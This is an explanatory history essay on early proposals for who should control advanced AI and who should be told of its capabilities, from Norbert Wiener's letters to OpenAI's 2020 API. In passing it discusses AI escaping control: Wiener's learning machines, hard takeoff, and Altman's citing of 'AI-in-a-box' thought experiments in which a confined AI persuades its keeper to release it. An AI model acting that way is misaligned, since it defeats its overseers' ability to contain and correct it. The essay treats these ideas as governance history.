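# How AI developers proposed to govern advanced AI and share news of its capabilities before commercial models

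## The two questions, the people who asked them and the records they left

Between the late 1940s and 2020, computer scientists, company founders and donors proposed rules for a kind of artificial intelligence that nobody had yet built. They were answering two questions. Who should control AI once it becomes very powerful? And who should hear about it when an AI system becomes more capable: the public, a government, a company's board, rival developers, or nobody outside the laboratory?

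The answers depend on each other. A government agency can restrain only the projects it knows about, and a board can veto a dangerous release only if staff tell it what the system can do. News can also weaken control, since a developer who learns that a rival is close may hurry and test less.

The early period of these proposals ended on 11 June 2020, when OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, opened an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to its GPT-3 language models and receive text in reply. Most AI systems did one job, but OpenAI (2020) wrote at the launch that this one would let users try "virtually any English language task". VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that access was free for the first two months and limited to qualified customers. By September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft,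 OpenAI (2020) was calling the API its first commercial product. The laboratory had still described itself in a draft announcement of March 2019, fifteen months before the launch, as working "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

Companies had put narrower AI to commercial use well before that. *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019) listed systems that recommended apps in Google's Play Store, saved energy in its data centres and extended the battery life of Android phones. Each had a single purpose, known to its maker. OpenAI admitted that it could not foresee everything people would do with a general-purpose model. It therefore kept the model itself and gave customers access only through an interface, reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and reserved the right to cut customers off. Terms of sale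 now covered who could use a powerful model and what they learned about it.

### The people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers took the goal of general machine intelligence seriously. Google bought the company in January 2014.

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" developed it first. OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer. *OpenAI Announced*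 (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day. The donors, who included Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

The circle around the two laboratories was small, and several people in it held more than one role. Dario Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 blog posts on AI regulation, later led safety work at OpenAI, and left in 2020 to co-found a competitor, Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky also read those drafts. He helped lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave OpenAI $30 million, and by 2019 sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who worked on Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose website carried Conn's copy of the press release. Because these people had been reading each other's drafts, agreement among several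 of them should count for less than agreement among strangers.

### The ideas they shared

Both laboratories were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Gubrud's 1997 definition, which describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do the work of human intelligence in industry or war.

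OpenAI used a more economic definition in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A draft that Altman sent Musk about a week earlier used the phrase "creative work", which is a lower bar if one expects machines to master writing before manual work such as plumbing. Altman's term in 2015 was superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), which sets the bar above human ability.

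The definition of AGI matters mainly because it determines when developers must keep the promises they tied to AGI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also cites press reports of a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system might pass the Charter's test years before or after it met this profit threshold.

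A second shared idea was that developers could end up in a race. Two developers may both want to be careful, but care takes time, and each knows that the other might finish first. Each therefore has a reason to skip some of the care, even if both would prefer that neither did. The Charter describes the worry as "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Altman's remark about Google shows how the same reasoning can lead someone to start a laboratory, which adds another competitor.

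How bad a race to build advanced AI would be depends on how fast capability rises near the end. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone else to respond, perhaps because it improves itself. Whoever controls the leading project then has great power, and a warning a month later comes too late. If capability instead rises over years, rivals can catch up and legislators can learn from accidents. In a January 2016 email, Sutskever argued that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware.

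*Machine intelligence, part 2*, one of the 2015 blog posts, has the clearest early discussion of what a developer would share. In it, Altman wanted governments to regulate the development of SMI and companies to show regulators "their current capabilities" periodically, but he thought that companies "shouldn't have to disclose how they're doing what they're doing". A regulator could learn that a program writes convincing fake news without learning how to build it.

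The argument for sharing capabilities but not methods is that methods are easy to copy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that others could re-implement a published algorithm almost immediately. But competitors can also learn from a convincing demonstration that some approach works, and often which one, and that can be most of what they need. OpenAI's founders also distinguished the benefits of AI from its capabilities and methods, and Sutskever wrote in the same January 2016 email that the "Open" in the company's name referred to the benefits.

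### The records

Published statements are the easiest records to check, because they have a date and an author who has to stand by them. But they are also written for an audience. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to Altman about the announcement's opening paragraphs: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The announcement was therefore a recruitment advertisement, even if it can also be read as a plan for governing AI.

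Publishers can change their statements afterwards, too. In Conn's copy, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. On the company's website in 2026, the announcement by OpenAI (2015) still had its original date, but "safely" was missing from the end of the sentence. The page didn't note the change or show whether it was a deliberate revision or a copy-editor's tidying of an awkward phrase.

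Private emails are franker, and so many are available because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court documents and others that OpenAI posted in its own defence, so the two sides in the dispute selected most of what outsiders can read. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted private notes selectively, and it printed longer passages of its own choosing with the lawyers' extracts in blue.

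Other parts of the correspondence are redacted. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)", and the rest of that message is blacked out. The correspondents also kept some matters out of email. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he wanted to discuss fundraising and hardware in a meeting and "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

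The copies also differ in quality. OpenAI released the text of a November 2015 email in which Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. The source for an October 2015 message, in which Altman called a safety board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, is a journalist's summary of a trial exhibit in The Verge Today's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). The summary quotes Altman's phrase but omits much of the surrounding text.

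Recollections fill some of the gaps in the emails. Page Hedley, whom OpenAI hired in 2017 as a policy and ethics adviser, has described proposing a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley and other former staff gave their accounts to journalists almost a decade later, after several of their colleagues had left for a competitor, and OpenAI disputes parts of what they said. Without notes from the time, a recollection is good evidence that people discussed an idea but poor evidence of how seriously they meant it.

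Contracts and charters contain commitments, which most of the other records do not, but they can leave terms undefined and can later be replaced. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter does not say who would estimate that chance. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. Drafts need even more care because their terms can change quickly. A term sheet of September 2016 would have had OpenAI "evangelize" Microsoft's products in return for cheap computing power, but within an hour of Musk's objecting, Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the demand.

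Formal models, such as mathematical models of a race between developers, state every assumption, unlike memoirs. Their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions, which include how much speed a developer loses by being careful, something nobody had measured before 2020. The release of a real AI model shows what people did when they had to choose. The main example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to publish its language model GPT-2 in stages, but this is a single case involving a system that was weak by later standards, and nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model on the first day.

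Surveys can show whether researchers outside the two laboratories agreed with them, but they only record opinions, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This differs slightly from the Charter's definition of AGI.

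The public record is also uneven. The lawsuit revealed OpenAI's founders arguing about board seats, but little of DeepMind's internal discussion is public. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about the ethics board connected with the 2014 sale, and DeepMind would not say who sat on it or what it discussed. Hassabis did tell the newspaper in January 2016 that the board had convened and that it was "an internal board". OpenAI therefore dominates any list of early proposals, partly because the lawsuit made its records public.

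### The proposals by date

Computer scientists had been publishing on both questions since 1947. From 2014 the people making proposals were also the ones building the systems.

| Date | Proposal | Who controls | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ethics board after Google's purchase of DeepMind | Google, alongside an internal board | Nobody outside, as far as The Guardian could learn |
| 2015 | Altman's blog post on regulating SMI | Governments; in the US, a new agency | Regulators, who periodically see capabilities |
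| June 2015 | Altman's email to Musk on a new laboratory | A foundation with five governors | Undecided; an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source |
| October and November 2015 | Altman's emails on a "second key" and on board consent | A board that can block dangerous releases | That board |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founding announcement | A nonprofit | Everyone, through papers, blog posts and code |
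| January 2016 | Sutskever's email on openness | No one named | Fewer people as AI gets closer |
| July 2017 | Brockman's email on OpenAI's path | A nonprofit, then a for-profit company, then a government project | No one named |
| September 2017 | Musk's email on a for-profit OpenAI | Musk at first, then a board of 12 to 16 | No one named |
| 2017 | Hedley's presentation, from later recollection | A coalition of laboratories, working with an international body | No one named |
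| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI, unless a safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI first | The public, with less general research and more on safety, policy and standards |
| March 2019 | OpenAI's capped-profit company, with a ceiling on investors' returns | The nonprofit's board | No one named |
| 2019 | Staged release of GPT-2 | OpenAI | The public, in steps |
| June 2020 | OpenAI's API | OpenAI, which approves uses and can end access | Approved customers and a few outside researchers |

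The right-hand column contains much less than the left. Only Altman's blog post names an outside authority that would regularly see what a company's systems can do. In the legible parts of the 2017 emails, the founders discuss details such as vote percentages and the rules for removing a director, but they never settle who would be told if one of their experiments worked.

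## What computer scientists published on control and disclosure, 1947 to 2012

In January 1947 the Atlantic Monthly printed a letter in which Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused to share a technical paper he had written for a US government research committee during the Second World War. The letter was his reply to a research scientist at a large aircraft company, who was working on guided missiles and had asked for a copy.

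### Wiener's two letters

Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made this custom dangerous, because spreading information about a weapon makes it practically certain that someone will use it. He thought guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians, so he would not help their makers. He also did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

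Wiener also disliked official secrecy. Wartime rules had stopped scientists from talking to colleagues on related projects or even the same one, and he believed that keeping such rules in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. In his view, the physicists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least. "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate," he wrote. Under his approach, each scientist would decide what to disclose and to whom. He drew other scientists' attention to his letter so that they could make their own decisions.

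Wiener also saw that his refusal was only a protest, since the government owned the paper and the company could ask the government for it. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that some of Wiener's critics had worse morals but better logic. Withholding information keeps it secret only if nobody else has it. Wiener kept to his rule, but missile development went on without him.

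Two years later, Wiener faced the same problem with factories. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described the fast computer as an ideal "central nervous system" for automatic machinery. A leading industrial corporation then asked him whether it should start making control mechanisms. He would have advised building a cheap, small, fast computer, feeding it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, using its output to turn shafts, and sending the shafts' positions back to it for correction. With a new program for each job, the same apparatus could run an assembly line without workers.

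Wiener turned the corporation down, but this time he also wrote to Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union. In the letter, dated 13 August 1949, Wiener (1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*) predicted an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced factories to replace conscripted workers with machines. He proposed that the union either take part in producing the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or try to suppress the ideas altogether. He offered to support either policy without payment.

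Wiener's plan was to give workers a head start over the companies that stood to profit at their expense. They would need enough time to use it, and Wiener warned that the ideas were "very much in the air". If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would have to look for an employer with a liberal and honest labour policy, but he admitted he knew of none both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

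Reuther's union neither went into the business of making such machines nor suppressed them. Managers heard the general forecast from Wiener himself. Around 1950 he was guest of honour at a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, and TIME's *Come the Revolution* reported that many businessmen agreed with him that the revolution had begun. The New York Times had invited him in 1949 to describe the coming machine age for its readers, but its Sunday editor asked for a rewrite and the newspaper never printed the result. Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949) lay in MIT's archives until a researcher found it in December 2012.

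### Wiener against Samuel

By 1960 Wiener was also worried that even the people running a machine might not find out what it was doing in time to stop it.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to favour whatever went with winning. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this the machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and concluded that they had escaped their maker's "completely effective control".

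Wiener's argument requires only that a machine be faster than people, not cleverer. People may eventually work out why a machine did something, but if that takes longer than the action, their criticism comes too late. An off switch does not help an operator who does not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. A factory owner who programs a plant for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In the worst case, a military machine that had learned from war games might win on points and destroy the country, if the rules of the games left out what the country really wanted.

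He said people should be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into such a machine was the one they really desired. He did not suggest that anybody check this, and he named no agency to inform. He also rejected the assumption that using new powers faster was always better.

Samuel replied in the same journal, Science, that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. In his view, its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer wrote.

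Samuel's answer works well against some of Wiener's article, such as the passage likening machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. It is weak against the rest because Samuel was writing about where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener worried mainly about when people discover the effects of those aims. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. A programmer who writes the rules for deriving subsidiary aims may still fail to foresee which ones will follow, much as Samuel could write a program that beat him.

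Samuel's disagreement with Wiener mattered for policy because, if Samuel was right, the programmer already had control and there was no special danger to warn about. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in draft comments on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. He fairly pointed out that the automatic factory had taken much longer than Wiener expected, partly because nobody had understood how much even menial factory work depends on sight. But he also expected computers to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them, and he suspected that this would have made Wiener worry more.

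The British statistician I. J. Good had meanwhile made a proposal about control that went well beyond Wiener's letters. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one, after which science would advance explosively. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably decide to join together. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He did not explain how the UN would gain control of the machine, or who should be told while it was being built. No government took up the plan, and it is hard to judge how seriously he meant it, since the essay also contains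 the line "Oracles of the world unite!"

In 1972, ten researchers, including John McCarthy and Donald Michie, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, describes their approaches as varied and contradictory.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up a panel on long-term AI futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They were established figures in the field, among them Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun.

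AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. It said the panel was also to consider whether to write guidelines for research and policies that would constrain how autonomous systems behave. After some months of email and telephone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

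Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison between AI researchers and the biologists. The biologists had met soon after a moratorium on their own research, with urgent decisions to make about a fast-moving technique. AI had advanced gradually, and its researchers openly said the pace was a bit disappointing.

The panel was sceptical overall that computers would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It still saw value in research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was. A second subgroup, which looked at nearer-term problems, worried that criminals or hostile governments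 might build malware that learns about its victims over long periods. It wanted defensive research to begin before anyone had seen such an attack. A third subgroup considered, among other things, who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen.

The panel's main idea on disclosure was to reassure people outside the field. Its subgroup on long-term risks suggested that scientists tell them radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why experts felt comfortable. The interim report does not propose that researchers withhold a result or notify a government of one, and it leaves control with whoever already had it. This was a reasonable position for people who expected slow progress and saw no sign of an intelligence explosion, but it left the field with no procedure to follow if they were wrong.

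Panel members presented their findings to fellow researchers in Pasadena in July 2009, at a session announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). As of that August, a final report was still forthcoming. Three years later, a book on the singularity included the panel's work, still labelled interim, as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traced that long-running programme of reviews back to the panel.

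In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He wrote that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

### The case for building AGI in the open

Ben Goertzel was one of a small group of researchers who had expected AGI all along and were trying to build it. Legg had suggested the term to him for a book. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduces Goertzel as chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of a series of AGI conferences. He and his colleague Joel Pitt worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and in February 2012 they published an explanation of why they thought making the code public was safer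 than keeping it secret.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) distrusted any "self-appointed elite" that claims to know what is best for everyone. They argued that even a saintly elite would not be secure, since outsiders could seize the project by force, its leaders could be subverted, or a member could defect with the technology. They also argued that secrecy hides mistakes, because programmers find more bugs when many people can read the code, and outside theorists can look for flaws in a design only if they can see it.

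Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had made a more political version of the argument a few years earlier in *Open Source AI*. He argued that the designers and funders of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and that people who act for others are less likely to become corrupt when those others can see what they do. He wanted the law to recognise this relationship and require open designs. Governments keep the details of nuclear weapons secret, but Hibbard thought AI was different. An elite that used nuclear weapons would destroy much of the wealth it hoped to rule over, which gives it a reason not to use them, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would lose nothing and become more powerful.

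The danger of open code is that a malicious group could use it to build something terrible. Hibbard relied on well-meaning developers to outcompete such groups and expected progress to be gradual enough for democratic governments to respond. Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge already in print, apparently because people with the skill to turn research into working systems seldom join them. They admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends. They called their preference for openness intuitive and considered neither approach a panacea.

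Goertzel and Pitt had little hope of help from governments. Before some "AGI Sputnik moment" convinced the public that human-level AI was near, a ban would have to cover useful products such as search engines and trading software, because nobody could draw a firm line between those and early AGI. They cited a workshop where a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards human-level AI and reached no definite conclusion. After such a moment, the technology would be so valuable that some countries would refuse to give it up, and a ban could leave the first AGI to the least scrupulous of them. Unlike a nuclear test, an AI project gives off no signal that other countries can detect from far away. These strong objections to a ban apply less to milder measures, such as requiring known companies to report what their systems can do, which Goertzel and Pitt did not examine in detail.

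Their plan was to keep everyone informed and give no single body control. Some of the nine measures in the paper's title are hard to reconcile with that. One was to keep the early stages of an AI's self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. An open project can do this with its own system, but it cannot make anyone who copies the code do the same. They also hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went wrong, but conceded that this might fail if one suddenly became far more capable than the others. Their last measure was to build AGI sooner, before computing infrastructure became so plentiful that people with little interest in ethics could build it by brute force.

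Goertzel and Pitt were already following their own proposal, since OpenCog's code was public. In 2012 they were using it to control video game characters, so publishing the code had not yet given strangers anything dangerous.

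## What AI founders asked for in public, 2014 to 2018

Goertzel and Pitt had expected little help from governments, but within three years people with much more money and influence were asking governments to step in. In 2014 Elon Musk likened AI developers to people summoning demons that they think they can control, as KQED recalled in *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, but he offered no plan with this warning. Sam Altman published a plan in *Machine intelligence, part 2* in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

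### Altman's plan for a regulator

Altman generally thought that governments over-regulate technology, but he made an exception for superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) because he thought it might threaten humanity's survival. He wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He worried both about people using machine intelligence to wreck financial markets or air traffic control and about an SMI behaving unpredictably by accident.

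Altman thought a new agency would have to do the work in the US, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". He was probably alluding to the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. As a precedent for state control of private discoveries, he cited SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, which the US government classified although a private company had developed it. But a government can classify only methods it knows about, and Altman wanted to let companies keep their methods to themselves, so the precedent suits a stronger power than the one he requested.

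The agency would monitor companies by having them periodically show what their systems could do. It would also search the world for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or seemed to be getting help from one. This search was his only provision for developers who never volunteered for a demonstration, and he didn't explain how it would overcome the detection problem that Goertzel and Pitt had raised. Press coverage also obscured the idea. VentureBeat, reporting on the day the essay appeared, described it as a system for "measuring the benefit of use or training of machine intelligence".

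To prevent accidents, Altman then suggested that the law could require developers "beyond a certain checkpoint" to work only on airgapped computers, which have no connection to an outside network. It could also require a person to intervene before each new round of software self-improvement, and third parties to review certain parts of the code. He was "not very optimistic" that these rules would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He pointed to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI that can only talk persuades its keeper to let it out.

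Altman also wanted to build rules into the first superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). It would have to avoid causing direct or indirect harm to humanity, detect other SMIs under development "but take no action beyond detection", and otherwise have no effect on the world. He presumably wanted to stop the first developer from using its SMI to overpower everyone else.

These rules are hard to combine. Altman equated the ban on harm with Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", which in Asimov's fiction also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. A machine that followed Asimov's version and detected a rival that threatened humanity would have to act, which Altman's rule on detection forbids. He also did not say whom the machine would tell. Under a strict reading, even a message to the regulator might count as action, so the machine could detect a dangerous project without anyone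 learning of it. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules.

Finally, he asked for generous research funding for groups that complied, especially those working on safety, and for a long-term plan for living alongside SMI. He thought the most optimistic version of that plan was some kind of merger between humans and machines, but was content to leave the plan for later.

Altman expected much of the enforcement to come through funding, because most venture capital firms and large companies avoid breaking major laws, and he thought a well-funded group was more likely to build SMI than "a lone wolf in a garage". Some people feared that another country would build it first. He replied that a little regulation would not cancel out the head start and talent of US companies, an argument that weakens as the head start shrinks.

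He conceded that the proposals were "not nearly specific enough" and called them the beginning of a conversation. He thanked seven people for reading drafts and singled out Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"). Amodei evidently read them with some care, but the acknowledgement does not show which ideas he contributed or whether he agreed with all of them.

### Musk and the governors

Elon Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, in July 2017. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk replied that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He said that regulators usually step in after years of harm and public outcry, which would be too late with AI.

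Musk argued for a regulator because AI developers were racing each other. Shareholders would complain if one company slowed down alone, he said, but a regulator could slow all of them down together. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Few people would abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, objected to making rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with" (Spokane Public Radio, *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). He also asked what kind of regulation there could be "beyond slow down" (Hagemann, *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, 2017). Musk answered that government should first set up an agency to "gain insight" and then make rules to protect public safety.

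That order of steps meets Ducey's objection, since officials would learn the facts before writing any rules. But Musk had also told the governors that regulators should make companies pause and let them continue only when "convinced that it is safe to proceed", which amounts to a licence for developing AI. On a Tesla earnings call at the start of August, after Mark Zuckerberg and others had criticised him, Musk stressed the milder part of his proposal. "Insight is different from oversight," he said, as quoted in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017), and he denied wanting to stop AI development.

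State governors were also an odd audience for Musk's proposal, because GeekWire reported that he wanted the federal government to set up the agency, which governors have no power to do. John Hickenlooper of Colorado nevertheless liked the idea and thought governors from both parties could work through possible responses. He also gave a good reason to start early: regulating an established industry means taking something away from people who already have it.

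Critics mostly attacked the licence. Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* argued that such a regulator would forbid anything with uncertain and potentially dangerous results, a policy it summarised as "Never do anything for the first time." Hagemann expected companies to move their research abroad. According to Rindels's *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, Musk had told the governors that companies would "squawk" but stay, citing Boeing as an example. Hagemann's point is stronger than the Boeing comparison, because an AI laboratory can move more easily than an aircraft factory, particularly if it rents its computers through the cloud. But an occasional demonstration for officials would burden a company much less than a licence, and would give it little reason to leave.

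Others thought Musk was too early. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) quoted Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers and found that most expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. Walsh still wanted immediate rules for "the stupid AI we have today", such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. The writer Martin Ford thought the dangers Musk described were at least 30 to 50 years away and feared that restrictions would help China. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming", though he wanted research on "AI guardians" that would monitor other AI systems.

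A long timeline is a good argument against writing detailed rules for superhuman AI, but a weaker one against having officials follow the technology, since they would be among the first to notice if the forecasts were wrong. Altman himself had thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks first responded to Musk with a jibe, which Axios reported in *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*: "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." That December, in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, Brooks challenged people who wanted to control AI research to name one person who would have to behave differently and to explain how this would make the world safer. He wrote that he had not seen anyone suggest an explicit law or rule.

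Altman had suggested several safeguards, including disconnected computers and outside code review. Brooks either missed them or thought them too vague to count. His challenge still exposes a gap in the essay. Altman never defined the checkpoint at which the safeguards would apply, so a developer reading the essay in 2017 could not have worked out whether they already did.

### What OpenAI told Congress

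By then a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had recommended that industry keep government updated on its progress, including "the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". The council thought human-level general AI very unlikely within 20 years. It warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to monitor.

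OpenAI's Greg Brockman discussed the report before a Senate subcommittee in November 2016. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he said the US had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly", and asked for more research funding, public contests and careful government monitoring of the field, but not for a regulator. He proposed that officials meet companies and tell them what information the government needed. OpenAI and its peers would then track this in their own work and provide "the telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses". This arrangement would not oblige developers to share results they preferred to keep quiet.

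In April 2018, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, proposed a bigger role for government in testimony to a House subcommittee. He helped produce the AI Index, which tracks the field's progress, and had found that much of the necessary data did not exist. Researchers all used the same public test for image recognition, so Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, could report that accuracy had risen from about 85% in 2012 to around 98% five years later. He could give no such figures for self-driving cars, because their makers treated performance data as proprietary. Robotics had no standard test settings, and there was little information on where companies and public bodies were using AI.

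Clark wanted Congress to consider making one agency the "pre-eminent measurer of AI", and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He said the government would get a more reliable view by learning about AI for itself than by relying on him and the other witnesses, however well-meaning they were.

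But Clark did not propose requiring companies to hand over their figures, although he had just named secrecy as an obstacle. He doubted that traditional controls could work on software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary hardware. He put more faith in ethical norms, which legislators could later use as "templates for law", and he wanted it to become normal for companies to commit publicly to standards. As an example, he attached OpenAI's new Charter, in which OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. An agency that relied on published work would therefore have had less to measure.

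### What rivals agreed on

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft also made promises together, announcing the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Conn (2016) reported in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* that the partnership's co-chairs were Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel, and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* of "breaking down barriers between AI teams across leading companies".

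In the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, the members promised to try to ensure that AI would "benefit and empower as many people as possible" and to create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers, but they did not mention a race between developers. They committed to open research and dialogue on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications, which a company can support without revealing what its latest system does. They also thought AI developers should be accountable to "a broad range of stakeholders", but gave them no right to information. None of the eight tenets required a member that had built an alarming system to tell the government or the other members.

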